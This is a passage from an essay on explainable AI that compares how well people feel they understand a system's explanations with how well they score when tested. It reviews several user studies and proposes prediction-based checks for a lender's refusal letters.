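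The DR-Arg study measured both understanding and satisfaction. Ninety-seven people tried to find out why a home robot called Roomie was offline. About half read a single explanation, and the others could choose from four ready-made questions and stop when they liked. Everyone then took a four-question multiple-choice test and rated their satisfaction:

| | One explanation | Dialogue, one question asked | Dialogue, more questions asked |
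|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 49 | 11 | 37 |
| Correct answers out of 4 | 0.30 | 1.18 | 3.02 |
| Satisfaction out of 5 | 2.94 | 3.09 | 3.74 |

Each question had four options, so guessing would produce one correct answer on average. People who read one explanation did much worse, probably because they hadn't received most of the answers and some of the wrong options, such as a badly connected cable, sounded plausible. The study therefore shows that people who get more information can answer more questions, but not that arguing with a system helps them understand it. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to how many questions people could answer. Those who asked one question got about four times as many answers right as those who read one explanation, but were only slightly more satisfied.

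Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured only how well people felt they understood. They showed 128 people charts of how AI models make predictions, such as a patient's risk of dying, with and without a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" averaged 3.61 without the explanations and 3.96 with them. Trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

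The researchers did not test whether participants understood the models, and one of the explanations suggests another reason for the higher ratings. It accompanied an image highlighting a possible fault on a circuit board. The text said what the colours meant, then added that such highlighting had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention improvements like this. Felt understanding rose more for this image than for any of the other six examples. Reading that a method works well may make people more confident without teaching them how it works.

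Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding explanation could create an illusion of understanding. They cite Chromik and colleagues, who in 2021 applied the *illusion of explanatory depth*, an older idea from psychology, to explainable AI. People with this illusion think they know how something works until they have to explain it.

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared how well people felt they understood something with how well they did when tested. They had 85 students and graduates learn a concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle, each with one of four chatbots. One was an ordinary chatbot that answered in full. Another asked users to explain its answers back, a third presented counterarguments, and the fourth gave hints instead of solutions.

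After learning the concept, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3 on a written question. Those who explained the answers back rated their understanding lower (4.32) but scored higher (2.36). On a scale from 0 to 100, self-ratings exceeded scores by 28 points in the first group and 4 in the second.

Participants who explained the material back scored higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only the hints significantly improved tested understanding, and only on the coin puzzle. The three special chatbots also offered summaries and quizzes, which may account for some of the difference. The participants were also learning a subject, not finding out why a system had made a decision. Even so, the people who received complete answers from the ordinary chatbot felt they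 understood but scored lowest on both tasks.

### Checks that are harder to pass

The lender could ask the applicant to predict its next decision, for instance whether it would approve her if she paid off $1,000. If she thinks the limit is 45%, she will say yes and reveal her mistake. But she could easily guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question. If applicants who understand the refusal answer correctly 95% of the time and the rest guess, one right answer raises the probability that she understands from 0.845 to 0.912, not much more of an increase than her "OK" produced. Three right answers raise it to 0.974. Asking how much she could owe and still get a loan is more efficient, because hardly anyone would guess $20,000.

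The lender has to check these predictions against its real decisions, not its letter. An applicant who believes the false reason about her credit score can correctly work out what the letter implies and still be wrong about what the lender will do. Comparing her predictions with real decisions therefore also tests whether the letter gives the real reason.

Another check is to have her apply the reason to a new case. Suppose someone earns $60,000, owes $15,000 and has co-signed a $12,000 loan on which the borrower has never missed a payment. Applicants with different beliefs would reach these answers:

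| What the applicant believes | Debts she counts | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is 40% and co-signed loans count in full | $27,000, or 45% of income | Refuse |
| The limit is 45% | $27,000, or 45% of income | Approve |
| Co-signed loans count only after a missed payment | $15,000, or 25% of income | Approve |
| Only half of a co-signed loan counts | $21,000, or 35% of income | Approve |

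This case exposes all three mistakes, but only because its designer knew about them. If the person's own debts were $50,000, everyone would answer "refuse" and the lender would learn nothing. In the tutoring experiment by Nückles and colleagues, new cases also revealed a difference that a multiple-choice test had missed.

Asking the applicant to restate the reason can reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated. If the lender asks how she would explain the refusal to her brother, she may write that he must have missed a payment. But she could copy "my debts come to 46% of my income" from the letter without knowing the limit. The lender should therefore ask her to use her own words and to say what would have to change for it to approve her.

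Explaining something can also improve a person's understanding of it. As one participant told Eleftheriou and colleagues, "if I have to explain it, I first must understand". This is welcome in a conversation, but a lender that tests its letters by asking people to explain them may overestimate how well the letters work for applicants who only read them.

None of the three checks tests whether the lender's figures are correct. To find outdated records, the lender also has to ask her whether any of the figures look wrong.

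### What simulated listeners can replace

Simulated listeners are useful for checking what follows from a letter, given what its reader already believes. A program can represent one applicant who thinks the limit is 45% and another who counts half of her co-signed loan, then work out which false beliefs each letter would leave them with. It can do this for thousands of combinations of beliefs before any applicant reads a letter.

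A simulation can't show whether real people would notice a problem, ask about it or believe the answer unless it was built on knowledge of how people behave. In the simulations by Vasileiou and colleagues, the simulated listeners accepted everything the system told them, and dialogues with the largest sets of beliefs averaged up to 556 moves. In 62 of 64 settings, the dialogue left the listeners' beliefs closer to the system's than a single explanation did. Of the 48 real people who talked to Roomie, 11 stopped after one question.
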